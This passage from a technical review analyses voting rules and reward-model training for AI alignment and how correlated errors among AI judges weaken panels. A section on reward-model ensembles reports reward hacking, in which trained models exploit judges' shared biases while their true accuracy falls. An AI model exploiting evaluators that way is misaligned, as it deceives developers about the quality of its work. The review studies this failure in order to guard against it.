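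| Source of the reward | Win rate | Kemeny step |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 35.8% | no |
| Self-competitive ranking | 38.7% | no |
| Self-competitive ranking, eight votes | 40.0% | yes |
| Comparison with fixed anchors | 39.4% | no |
| Comparison with fixed anchors, eight votes | 41.3% | no |

The best result comes from comparing each response with eight fixed reference responses, or anchors, and counting its wins. This method does not use the Kemeny rule.

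Wang and colleagues also tested self-competitive ranking without the Kemeny step, sorting responses by their number of wins instead. This lowered the AlpacaEval2 score by 1.9 points with the larger reward model and 0.6 with a smaller one. On MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge, the scores fell by 1.5 and 1.3 points. All four differences favour the Kemeny step, but they are small. A win rate of 40% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.7 points, although using the same prompts for both versions makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The two versions can differ only on prompts with cycles or ties, because otherwise sorting by wins already gives the Kemeny ranking.

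Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from using rankings rather than probabilities. Extra computation does not explain it, since with the smaller reward model and an equal number of calls, the probability method reached at most 32.8%, compared with 36.4% for self-competitive ranking.

Complete rankings have a drawback as rewards because they omit the vote margins. The eight responses always receive 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.7. The training algorithm then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Apart from a bonus for correct formatting, every prompt therefore produces the same eight values, whether the judge preferred the top response by eight votes to none or by five to three. Wang and colleagues want reward differences to reflect differences in quality, and the margins would be more informative about those differences than the ranking.

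### Six language models as judges

The peer-evaluation study *LLMs Judge Themselves* computes a Kemeny ranking by default. Six GPT-4o and Claude models answered each question, then ranked all six answers, including their own. The study compared the combined ranking for each question with human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for one of two AI answers.

The table shows the average correlation with the human ranking on five of the ten question sets. The Copeland rule orders candidates by their pairwise wins minus losses. The Dodgson rule orders them by the minimum number of swaps between neighbours needed to make each one a Condorcet winner, from fewest to most.

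| Questions | Kemeny | Borda | Copeland | Dodgson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.695 | 0.670 | 0.665 | 0.659 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.707 | 0.662 | 0.664 | 0.681 |
| Following instructions | 0.621 | 0.565 | 0.570 | 0.600 |
| Programming | 0.596 | 0.540 | 0.551 | 0.613 |
| Creative writing | 0.486 | 0.406 | 0.445 | 0.482 |

Kemeny's average was higher than Borda's and Copeland's on all ten sets, usually by 0.02 to 0.06. The advantage is consistent but small compared with the variation between questions, whose standard deviation ranged from about 0.24 to 0.54. Part of that variation is due to the design, because the human ranking describes the models' overall quality in a subject. If a weaker model gives the best answer to one question, judges who notice this lower the correlation.

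The study also reports a method called Kendall aggregation, which provides an unintended check on these differences because it is the same rule as Kemeny when all rankings are complete. It scored 0.01 to 0.04 lower than Kemeny, a gap often more than half as large as Kemeny's lead over Borda. Ties may explain the gap, since six judges can split three to three, which often leaves several Kemeny rankings to choose from. If a program breaks ties in the order in which it lists the models, its score will rise whenever that order resembles the human ranking. Reporting which pairs of models keep the same order in every Kemeny ranking would separate the effect of the rule from that of the tie-break.

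The study also examined whether the models favoured their own answers. Removing each model's rank for itself changed the models' average places in the Kemeny rankings by at most about 0.3 on the three question sets written for the study. A limited effect is expected, because a judge's view of its own answer is only one of six votes on each comparison.

An audit can also catch simple mistakes. The paper illustrates the Kemeny rule with the rankings A > B > C, B > A > C and C > A > B, and gives B > A > C as the result. But A beats both B and C by two votes to one, so A is the Condorcet winner and must come first. The correct result is A > B > C, which has three pairwise disagreements with the input rankings, while B > A > C has four.

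## What survives when a reward model is trained

Most developers pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model to them instead of computing a Kemeny ranking. The resulting order depends on the training loss, which pairs the annotators compared, and which rewards the network can represent.

### The training loss and the Borda count

The standard loss adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the reward model assigns to the recorded choices. A choice with a predicted probability of 90% adds 0.11, and one with a predicted probability of 10% adds 2.30. If annotators compare every pair equally often, training minimizes

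$$L(r)=-\sum_{x\neq y} w(x,y)\,\ln P(x\succ y)$$

where P is the Bradley–Terry probability. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero, so every response x satisfies

$$\sum_{y\neq x}P(x\succ y)=\sum_{y\neq x}w(x,y)$$

The right-hand side is x's Borda score divided by the number of voters. The left-hand side is x's predicted number of wins in its m − 1 comparisons, according to the fitted rewards. If r(x) > r(z), x has a better predicted chance than z of beating any third response, and a better than even chance of beating z. The left-hand side is then larger for x than for z, so x also has the higher Borda score. The fitted rewards therefore rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores.

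Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (*Distributional Preference Learning*, 2023) prove this for infinite data, uniformly random pairs and unrestricted rewards. They add a small penalty on large rewards, because otherwise a response that everyone ranks first would have no finite best reward. Their theorem covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the choices but is not an input to the reward model. Examples are the annotator's identity and, if the training data mix both kinds of judgement, whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

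Suppose three annotators rank A > B > C and two rank B > C > A. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the same profile with favourite colours. A beats both B and C by three to two, and A > B > C is the only Kemeny ranking because a majority submitted it. But the Borda scores are 7 for B, 6 for A and 2 for C. Minimizing the loss gives B a reward of 1.55 and A a reward of 1.24, if we set C's to 0.

| Pair | Share of annotators | Fitted probability |
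|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The unanimous preference for B over C raises B's reward above A's. This profile has no cycle, so some reward function agrees with every majority. Liu and colleagues distinguish such profiles from the narrower class that the Bradley–Terry model can fit exactly. Outside that class, training can only approximate the preference shares, and the approximation can reverse a majority.

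Several guarantees survive because the Borda rule has them too. If all annotators prefer x to y, x gets the higher reward. The same is true if the share who prefer x exceeds the one-pair threshold of 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of responses. A Condorcet winner can't finish last, because it wins more than half of its pairwise votes and so has an above-average Borda score. But it is certain to come first only if its share against every rival exceeds 1 − 1/m. With three responses that is two thirds, and A has only 60%. The extended Condorcet and Smith criteria, which need only bare majorities, do not survive.

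### The choice of pairs to label

The Borda result also needs balanced data. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the fitted rewards depend on how the dataset samples its comparisons. In the example with five annotators, A and B get equal rewards if the dataset contains exactly twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, and A comes first if it contains more than that. A also comes first if nobody compares A with C, because the rewards can then match both remaining majorities. Whoever selects the pairs can therefore change the winner even though the annotators' opinions stay the same.

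Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it violates basic majority criteria. They answer that it satisfies pairwise majority and Condorcet consistency under certain assumptions about the preferences. According to Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, the main assumption is that a single evaluator labels each comparison.

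The Borda result helps explain this. With one label per pair, every share in the data is 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score is the number of comparisons it won. A response that won all its comparisons comes first, and if the labels form a ranking, the rewards reproduce it.

However, a single label is a poor guide to what a panel prefers. If we draw one of the five annotators at random for each pair, the Condorcet winner of the labels is B with a probability of 40% and A with a probability of 36%. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle. A large dataset also contains many similar pairs labelled by different people. If the network gives similar responses similar rewards, those labels will partly average out, and the result will probably move back towards the Borda order.

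Xiao and colleagues also change the loss so that only the majority's side of each pair counts. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that this implements the Copeland rule, which counts pairwise wins. A developer using this loss needs several labels per pair to know which side has the majority.

### When responses share parameters

So far, the reward of each response could vary independently of the others. A real reward model computes all rewards from the same parameters, so a change that raises the reward of one response usually changes other rewards too.

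Ge and colleagues study this in a setting they call *linear social choice*. A fixed network turns each response c into a list of d numbers, its feature vector x_c, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers:

$$r_\theta(c)=\theta_1x_{c,1}+\dots+\theta_dx_{c,d}$$

This is like training only the last layer of a reward model. Each voter has a vector of weights that determines their ranking. A linear reward rules out many rankings. If three responses have a single feature with the values 0, 1 and 2, it can produce only two of the six possible orders. With m responses and d features, there are at most about m^d possible orders, up to a constant factor in the exponent, compared with m! without the restriction.

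Ge and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry loss then violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, even if every voter provides a complete ranking. So do the other convex losses in common use. In a small example with three annotators, two have the weights (1, 2) and the third has the weights (−1, 0).

| Response | Features | Score from the first two | Score from the third | Fitted reward |
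|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (200, 100) | 400 | −200 | 0.87 |
| B | (100, 100) | 300 | −100 | 0.54 |
| C | (−1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −0.0012 |
| D | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three annotators prefer C to D, but D has the higher fitted reward. The order of the fitted rewards also contradicts A > B > C > D, the ranking that two of the three submitted. An unrestricted reward model would put C well above D, since their Borda scores are 5 and 2.

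*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why this happens. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large difference in reward in either direction increases the loss, which keeps the weights small. Training then finds the small weights that reduce the loss most. The features of C and D hardly differ, so ranking them correctly barely reduces the loss. The other pairs differ by a hundred units or more, so they determine the weights.

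The reversed difference is about a thousandth of a point, and it would hardly affect a language model trained on these rewards. The published proofs also reverse pairs of nearly identical responses. They show that no guarantee exists, but not how often a trained model reverses a unanimous preference that matters.

### Voting rules for linear rewards

Ge and colleagues show that changing the loss to penalize disagreements with the majority, instead of with each voter, restores pairwise majority consistency whenever a linear reward can represent the majority ranking. This change does not restore Pareto optimality, which no linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority can satisfy.

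Ge and colleagues' proof uses nine responses with four features each. One response beats each of the other eight by majority, but its features lie in the middle of theirs, and a weighted sum is never highest in the middle. Any linear reward must therefore rank some other response above it. For each response that could be ranked above it, they construct a panel of five voters who all prefer the middle response. The majorities are the same on every panel, so a rule that uses only majorities returns the same ranking for all of them. That ranking contradicts all five voters on at least one panel.

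Ge and colleagues instead propose *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, which fills the ranking from the top. First place goes to the response that beats the most others, among those that a linear reward can put first without reversing a unanimous preference. The rule fills each later place in the same way, keeping the earlier places fixed. It satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, and a response that most voters rank first always comes first.

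This works because Ge and colleagues assume that each voter's ranking matches some linear reward. Without that assumption, there may be no linear reward that respects all the unanimous pairs. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the rule then cannot even choose a candidate for first place. A Condorcet winner that few voters rank first can also miss first place, because it may be a compromise whose features lie between those of the other candidates.

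The linear version of the Kemeny rule considers only rankings that a linear reward can represent and returns the one with the fewest disagreements. Ge and colleagues prove that it keeps the consistency property and returns the majority ranking whenever that ranking is representable. But it violates Pareto optimality, which the ordinary Kemeny rule always satisfies.

Their example has six voters and 20 responses, in one pair and six groups of three. Each group has a standard order, and no linear reward can produce all seven standard orders at once, because its weights would have to satisfy θ₁ > θ₂ > … > θ₇ > θ₁. All six voters put the pair in its standard order, and each of them reverses a different group of three. Something has to be reversed, and the totals are:

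- If the ranking reverses the pair, it has 6 disagreements there and 3 in each of the six groups, or 24 in total.
- If it reverses a group of three, it has 15 disagreements there and 3 in each of the other five groups, or 30 in total.

The linear Kemeny rule therefore reverses the pair, even though all six voters agree on its order. Every voter ranks these two responses first and second, so the unanimous favourite comes second.

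The proofs for the ordinary Kemeny rule compare a ranking with another in which one or two responses have moved. With shared weights, there may be no linear reward that produces the second ranking, so the linear rule can go against even a unanimous preference. But if a linear reward can represent an ordinary Kemeny ranking, the linear rule returns such a ranking, and all the guarantees hold. A developer can check this by computing the Kemeny ranking and then solving a single linear program to see whether any weights put each response at least one point above the next.

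### Richer rewards and more even data

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible reward models, using polynomials of any fixed degree, can still violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. For degree d, their counterexample needs three voters and d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for linear rewards, 8 for quadratic ones and 112 for degree ten. All three voters prefer the same one of two nearly identical responses. The other responses are placed so that only one polynomial of that degree matches their best-fitting rewards, and that polynomial gives a higher reward to the response the voters like less.

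They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer, though only for Pareto optimality and with limits on the size of the parameters. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers of a fixed size.

These counterexamples require more responses as the reward model becomes more flexible. A network that is very large relative to its training data may therefore come close to the unrestricted case, in which Pareto optimality holds. But the relevant number of responses is the total in the training set, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt.

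Dong and colleagues argue that richer features can make the fit worse. They split the excess loss over the best possible predictor into two parts. One part comes from responses the features don't distinguish, and it shrinks as the features become richer. The other comes from shares that no set of rewards can match, such as those in a majority cycle, and their lower bound on this part grows as more cycles become visible. In their experiments, the total was often lowest with features of intermediate size.

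The argument needs a qualification. Richer features can't remove a cycle, but they also can't raise the lowest achievable loss on the same comparisons, because the model can still produce every reward function it could produce before. Any increase in loss in the experiments must therefore come from the fitting procedure or from limited data.

Hollender and Kraiczy have more success changing the data. They return to linear rewards and look at the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in each comparison. Training satisfies Pareto optimality if these differences all have the same length and point in all directions equally often, and if at least two voters have different weights. The guarantee covers every pair on which the voters would agree, including pairs not in the data.

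The proof relies on symmetry. With such even data, a voter's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of θ and the angle between θ and the voter's own weights. If θ goes against a direction that all voters prefer, we can rotate it towards that direction, without changing its length, so that it moves closer to every voter's weights. This lowers the loss, so the original θ did not minimize it.

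Evenly spread directions are not enough if the lengths of the differences vary with direction. A developer can easily fix the lengths by rescaling every difference to length 1 before computing the loss. In the example with three annotators, this step alone changes the fitted order to B > A > C > D. C is now above D, as all three wanted, but B is above A although two of the three prefer A. Making the directions more even is harder and may require reweighting the data or collecting new comparisons.

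Perfectly even data does not guarantee pairwise majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this criterion is desirable in this setting. If 51% of voters share one set of weights and 49% share another, it requires the reward model to follow the 51% completely, and to follow the other group instead if two voters in a hundred change their minds. The same objection applies to the Kemeny rule. A loss that produces a compromise between the groups may suit people with different values better.

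### Enforcing the axioms with slack

Nasipuri and colleagues keep the linear reward but add a separate correction, or *slack*, for each response:

$$r(c)=\theta_1x_{c,1}+\dots+\theta_dx_{c,d}+\varepsilon_c$$

Any ranking is possible with enough slack, so a linear program finds the smallest total slack that satisfies the axioms. It requires the preferred response to lead by a small fixed amount on every unanimous pair and every majority pair. If the majorities form cycles, the program first drops enough majority pairs to break every cycle.

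The slack belongs to particular responses, so only the linear part can score new ones. But the axioms hold only for the linear part and the slack together. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with one voter and four responses, each described by a single feature, with values −3, −2, −1 and 60. From best to worst, the voter ranks the responses −1, −2, 60, −3. The solution with the least slack has a negative weight, and its linear part reverses four of the six pairs, while a positive weight would reverse only two.

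They therefore propose a second program that also penalizes the linear part for each pair it gets wrong. They tested both programs on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts group statements for people who disagree. In each trial they sampled 500 questions, each with five people's rankings of four statements. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the linear part alone reversed, excluding majorities dropped to break cycles.

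| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Least slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Least slack with penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The paper calls the drop from 17.51% to 1.39% a 16.12% reduction, but it is 16.12 percentage points, or about 92% of the violations. The table also shows that the Bradley–Terry loss reverses a few unanimous preferences on real data.

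The comparison favours the new programs in two ways. They minimize something close to the number of reversed pairs, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss is designed to match the shares. The percentages also appear to describe the same pairs that the programs were fitted to. Each statement has 768 features, and 500 questions with four statements each provide only 1,500 independent differences. A model with that many weights can fit much of the data without learning anything that applies to new statements, so a fair comparison needs questions left out of the fitting.

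Even the penalty gives no guarantee for the linear part. An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of learned voting rules, that such soft constraints may fail silently. A developer would have to count the violations on new data to detect a failure.

Nasipuri and colleagues also claim that the reward with slack always puts a Condorcet winner first. This depends on which majorities the program drops. The main text lets it drop any set of majorities that breaks every cycle and contains no unanimous pair. Suppose A beats B, C and D, while B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. Dropping D over B is enough to break the cycle. If the program also drops A over B, the set still meets the stated conditions, but B can finish above A.

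The claim holds if the dropped set is *minimal*, meaning that restoring any of its majorities would bring back a cycle. No response beats a Condorcet winner, so its wins are never part of a cycle and a minimal set never contains them. The proof in the appendix instead orders the responses by number of losses and drops only the majorities that contradict this order. A Condorcet winner has no losses, so it comes first and keeps all its wins.

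If the program instead drops the set of majorities with the smallest total margin, the remaining majorities give a Kemeny ranking, and the reward with slack has all of the Kemeny guarantees. The weights must be margins, not the shares used in the paper's majority graph. With 19 voters, two majorities of ten to nine have a total margin of 2, while one majority of twelve to seven has a margin of 5. Their shares add up to 1.05 and 0.63, so a program that used shares would drop the one larger majority instead of the two smaller ones. The set with the smallest total margin is easy to find for the Habermas data, since each question has only four statements.

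### The case for the ordinary loss

A Kemeny ranking covers only the responses that the voters ranked. Reinforcement learning produces new responses and needs a reward model to score them. Hollender and Kraiczy accept that a reward model is needed and look for guarantees compatible with training it on a loss.

Pooled comparisons can also reflect how strong preferences are, which rankings leave out. In the example with five annotators, suppose the three who prefer A to B prefer it only slightly and would choose it in 55% of repeated comparisons. The other two strongly prefer B and would choose it 90% of the time. A then wins only 37% of the pooled comparisons with B. The reward model puts B first, which seems reasonable, since B is a good response for everyone and A is the worst one for two people.

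*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* supports this defence by analysing theoretically how useful the trained model is to users on average. If the responses in the training comparisons come from the same distribution as the language model's outputs before RLHF, the trained model can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. If the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless they differ greatly. A method can do well on average usefulness but badly at respecting majorities, or the reverse.

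How consistently people choose is only a rough measure of how much they care. Someone may always prefer the shorter of two answers but hardly mind getting the longer one. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. The majority gains a little while the minority loses a lot, but if everyone chooses consistently, the comparisons look the same as they would if the stakes were equal.

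Their method predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. On data that combined judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, it detected where the two goals conflicted. A developer can then see the disagreement but still has to decide how to resolve it.

Learning can also be combined with a voting rule. Ge and colleagues suggest fitting a separate set of weights to each annotator's comparisons and using it to predict that annotator's complete ranking. A voting rule can then combine the predicted rankings. With the Kemeny rule, this would also work for new responses, and all the majority guarantees would hold for the predicted rankings. Whether they also hold for the annotators' real preferences depends on how accurate the predictions are.

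## When the voters make the same mistakes

The Kemeny guarantees hold even if all the voters make the same mistakes. But shared mistakes make a panel's agreement weaker evidence that a response is better, or that most people would prefer it.

### The jury theorem and independence

The classical reason to trust a majority is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose one of two answers is correct and each voter picks it with the same probability p, greater than one half. If the voters err independently, the probability that the majority is right grows with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. With p = 0.6, a majority of nine is right 73% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. (The likelihood argument for the Kemeny rule needs the same independence.)

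The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that common causes make votes correlated, and so not independent, even when no voter influences another. For example, jurors hear the same witnesses, so a misleading witness misleads them all. Reward models may share pretraining text and preference data, and they all score the same response, whose confident tone may hide an error.

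Considering each set of circumstances separately may restore independence, but it can violate the theorem's other condition, that each judge is right more often than wrong. Among confident answers with a hidden error, the judges' remaining mistakes may well be independent, but each judge is probably wrong more often than right. The encyclopedia calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

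Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on nine tenths of prompts, and 30% of the time on the remaining tenth, where something misleads them all. Within each kind of prompt, the judges err independently. A majority of nine judges is then right 82% of the time, and larger panels approach 90% but never exceed it. On the misleading prompts, adding judges lowers the panel's accuracy, from 30% with one judge to 10% with nine. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* presents a general theorem for such cases, in which larger groups are more reliable but do not become infallible.

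### How many people to ask

To find out what most people prefer, a developer needs a random sample of them. Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading such a sample can be. With n independent voters, the probability that the share in the sample exceeds the population's share by ε or more is at most

$$e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Suppose a sample of people rank four responses, and 85% of them agree on the order of some pair. The developer wants to be 95% confident that more than three quarters of the population agree, because the one-pair threshold would then settle that pair in the population's own Kemeny ranking. Four responses form six pairs, and the sample could be misleading about any of them. Allowing each pair an error probability of 0.05/6 keeps the total below 0.05, which is known as a union bound. The required sample is

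$$n\ge\frac{\ln(6/0.05)}{2\cdot 0.1^2}\approx 239.4$$

or 240 people. The answer depends heavily on the gap between the two shares.

| Share in the sample | Population share to establish | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | above 0.75 | 958 |
| 0.85 | above 0.75 | 240 |
| 0.95 | above 0.75 | 60 |
| 0.85 | above 0.50 | 20 |

The last row matters for the extended Condorcet criterion, which needs only bare majorities. The number of pairs has less effect. With 20 responses and 190 pairs, the figure in the second row would rise only to 413. Hoeffding's inequality overstates how many people are needed, and an exact binomial calculation for the second row gives roughly half as many.

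All of these numbers assume independent random draws, but annotators who work for the same company and follow the same guidelines are not independent.

### The effective number of voters

Survey statisticians measure the loss from correlation with a formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook. Suppose k votes each have variance σ², and the average correlation between two of them is φ. The variance of their mean is

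$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl(1+(k-1)\varphi\bigr)$$

The mean of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of voters*:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

The effective number of voters is k when the voters are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. As k grows, it approaches 1/φ. With φ = 0.1, ten voters count as 5.3 independent voters, a hundred count as 9.2, and no number can count as more than 10.

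In the sampling example, suppose the 240 people come from 24 companies, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.1 between colleagues and none between companies. Each group of ten is then equivalent to about 5.3 independent people, and the whole sample to about 126. To match 240 independent people, the developer would need about 456 people sampled the same way.

The formula gives the exact variance of an average, but it doesn't determine how often a majority is right. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that the same pairwise correlations can produce very different majority accuracies. This happens because a majority's accuracy also depends on how often three or more voters err together.

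The formula can be far too optimistic, as when many models share a base model and each is right 70% of the time. On each question, each model independently has a 30% chance of repeating the base model's answer, and otherwise answers on its own. The correlation between two models is only 0.3², or 0.09, so the ceiling is 11 effective voters. Eleven independent voters with this accuracy would be right 92% of the time. But when the base model is wrong, only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the models are right on average. A very large panel therefore repeats all of the base model's mistakes and is right 70% of the time, the same as a single model.

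Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the general result for voters who may follow an opinion leader. Large majorities become infallible only if the probability of following the leader is below 1 − 1/(2p), which is about 29% for p = 0.7.

### A study of nine AI judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how correlated real AI judges are. It tested nine models from seven developers, with two each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

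The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. In AlphaNLI, the judge instead decides which of two hypotheses better explains what happened. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

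Kohli computed the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges. On MNLI the average was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent voters (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the equivalent above about 2.6 independent voters. Five judges are already equivalent to 1.96 on average, so the other four add only about 0.2.

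Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would be if the same judges erred independently. The simulation kept each judge's typical errors at each of three difficulty levels, which Kohli defined by how much the human annotators disagreed. The fourth row of the table comes from a replication on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

| Dataset | Effective voters | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
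|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On three of the four datasets, the best judge beat the majority vote of all nine. A developer without correct answers to compare against wouldn't know which judge that is, so a panel may still be better than picking one at random.

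The most important result for supermajority rules is that even requiring unanimity does not remove shared errors. The nine judges all agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors were independent, the figure would be about 0.02%.

The correlation hardly changed when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or made the models' answers more random. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased it and lowered the number of effective voters to 1.94. Choosing judges from different developers didn't help much either, because their errors were only slightly less correlated than those of judges from the same developer. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

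Kohli then tried to improve on the majority vote. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy raised the MNLI score from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, lowered it to 70.7%. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it closed about 11% of the gap between the panel and the independent prediction. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

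The evidence is limited to judges from 2024 and 2025 and to four tasks that ask for a choice from two or three options. Errors may be less correlated when judges assess long answers or code. The majority label is also not always correct. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer, so some of these "errors" are minority opinions. Minority opinions can't fully explain the correlation, though, because even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges counted as only 2.67 independent judges.

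It is also unclear how much of the correlation comes from the judges and how much from the questions. In Kohli's simulation, difficulty explained 7% of the accuracy gap on MNLI, and 13.5% with ten levels of difficulty instead of three. But the simulation measured difficulty by human disagreement, which is a rough measure of how hard an item is for a language model. An item may be easy for people and hard for any model, however the developer trained it. The majority is wrong in either case, but replacing some of the judges would help only if the errors come from the judges.

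Human panels did better in the study, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective voters out of ten, which corresponds to an average correlation between about 0.08 and 0.16. However, Kohli treated all annotators as interchangeable, drawing ten of each item's hundred labels at random instead of following the same ten people. These figures therefore describe a random panel from that pool, and ten people with the same background could be much more correlated.

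### Better models share more errors

Kohli's panel was small, but a much larger comparison supports the same conclusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Random choice is a low baseline because question writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, but tempting answers can't explain why some pairs of models agree so much more than others.

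Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for developer and architecture. Replacing every judge with a stronger one may therefore reduce the number of errors, but the remaining errors will probably be more alike.

Shared errors also bias evaluations. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, models weaker than that one scored too high, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the key contained the same mistake.

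Researchers can identify the shared mistake in some areas. *OSReward* (2026) examined judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Two thirds of their errors were accepting an incomplete task as a success, and this was the most common error for every judge. Adding more judges of this kind would not help a developer catch unfinished work.

Errors in forecasts are even more strongly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kish's formula, the three models count as 1.2 voters. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports an extreme case in which three models gave daily advice on 24 large American stocks. They nearly always advised buying, so their errors had a correlation of 0.96 and they counted as 1.03 voters. The majority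 was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for independent voters. The study covers few stocks and months, but it shows how a general tendency, here optimism, can make separate models almost interchangeable.

### Reward-model ensembles under search

So far the judges have assessed responses that someone else chose. When a developer uses a panel to train a language model or to pick the best of many drafts, the process searches for responses that the panel rates highly. If the judges share mistakes, this search will find responses that they wrongly rate highly.

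In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models. An ensemble gave better results than a single reward model, and it helped more if its members came from different pretraining runs than if they differed only in fine-tuning. But the researchers found that even in the more varied ensembles, all the members rewarded some of the same bad habits, so averaging could not remove the incentive. Language models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for good summaries wrote too much, and assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats.

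Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why with a simple decomposition. Suppose judge j gives a response the score

$$s_j=q+c+u_j$$

where q is the response's true quality, c is an error that all judges share, and u_j is judge j's own error. With J judges whose own errors are independent of each other and of c, the error of the average score has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

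Adding judges reduces the second term but not the first. Disagreement between the judges depends only on u, so it can be low even when the shared error is large. A developer who sends only disputed cases to human reviewers will therefore miss the errors that the judges share.

The scores can't reveal c either. If the true quality were q + c and there were no shared error, every judge's score would be the same. This is also true of rankings. Seven models that overrate length produce the same profile as seven accurate models in a world where longer answers are better. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence from outside the panel or an additional assumption.

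Searching makes the problem worse. If v is the variance of the average's error, and the errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution, then the chosen response's score overstates its quality by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

on average, where K is the number of candidates. (This leaves out any constant that the judges add to all responses to a prompt.) Going from 2 candidates to 32 multiplies the limit by about 2.2.

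In an experiment with school mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers from a small language model. The ensemble chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, and its scores were less inflated. The improvement was useful but small. The average of the five judges chose a correct answer on only 10% of the test prompts, although 37% had one among the 32. None of the more complicated ways of combining the scores chose clearly better than the plain average. In a separate test, four judges counted as only about 1.5 independent judges. The small model rarely solved these problems, so the results may be different for stronger models.

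*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows the same effect during training. The reward was an average over four evaluator models, including the model being trained. Accuracy on mathematics problems improved at first, then fell with longer training while the reward kept rising.

A Kemeny ranking stops one model from dominating through an extreme score, which is an advantage over averaging, but it does nothing about a preference that most of the models share. A response that exploits such a preference beats every other response by majority, so it is the Condorcet winner and comes first in every Kemeny ranking.

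### Correcting for correlation

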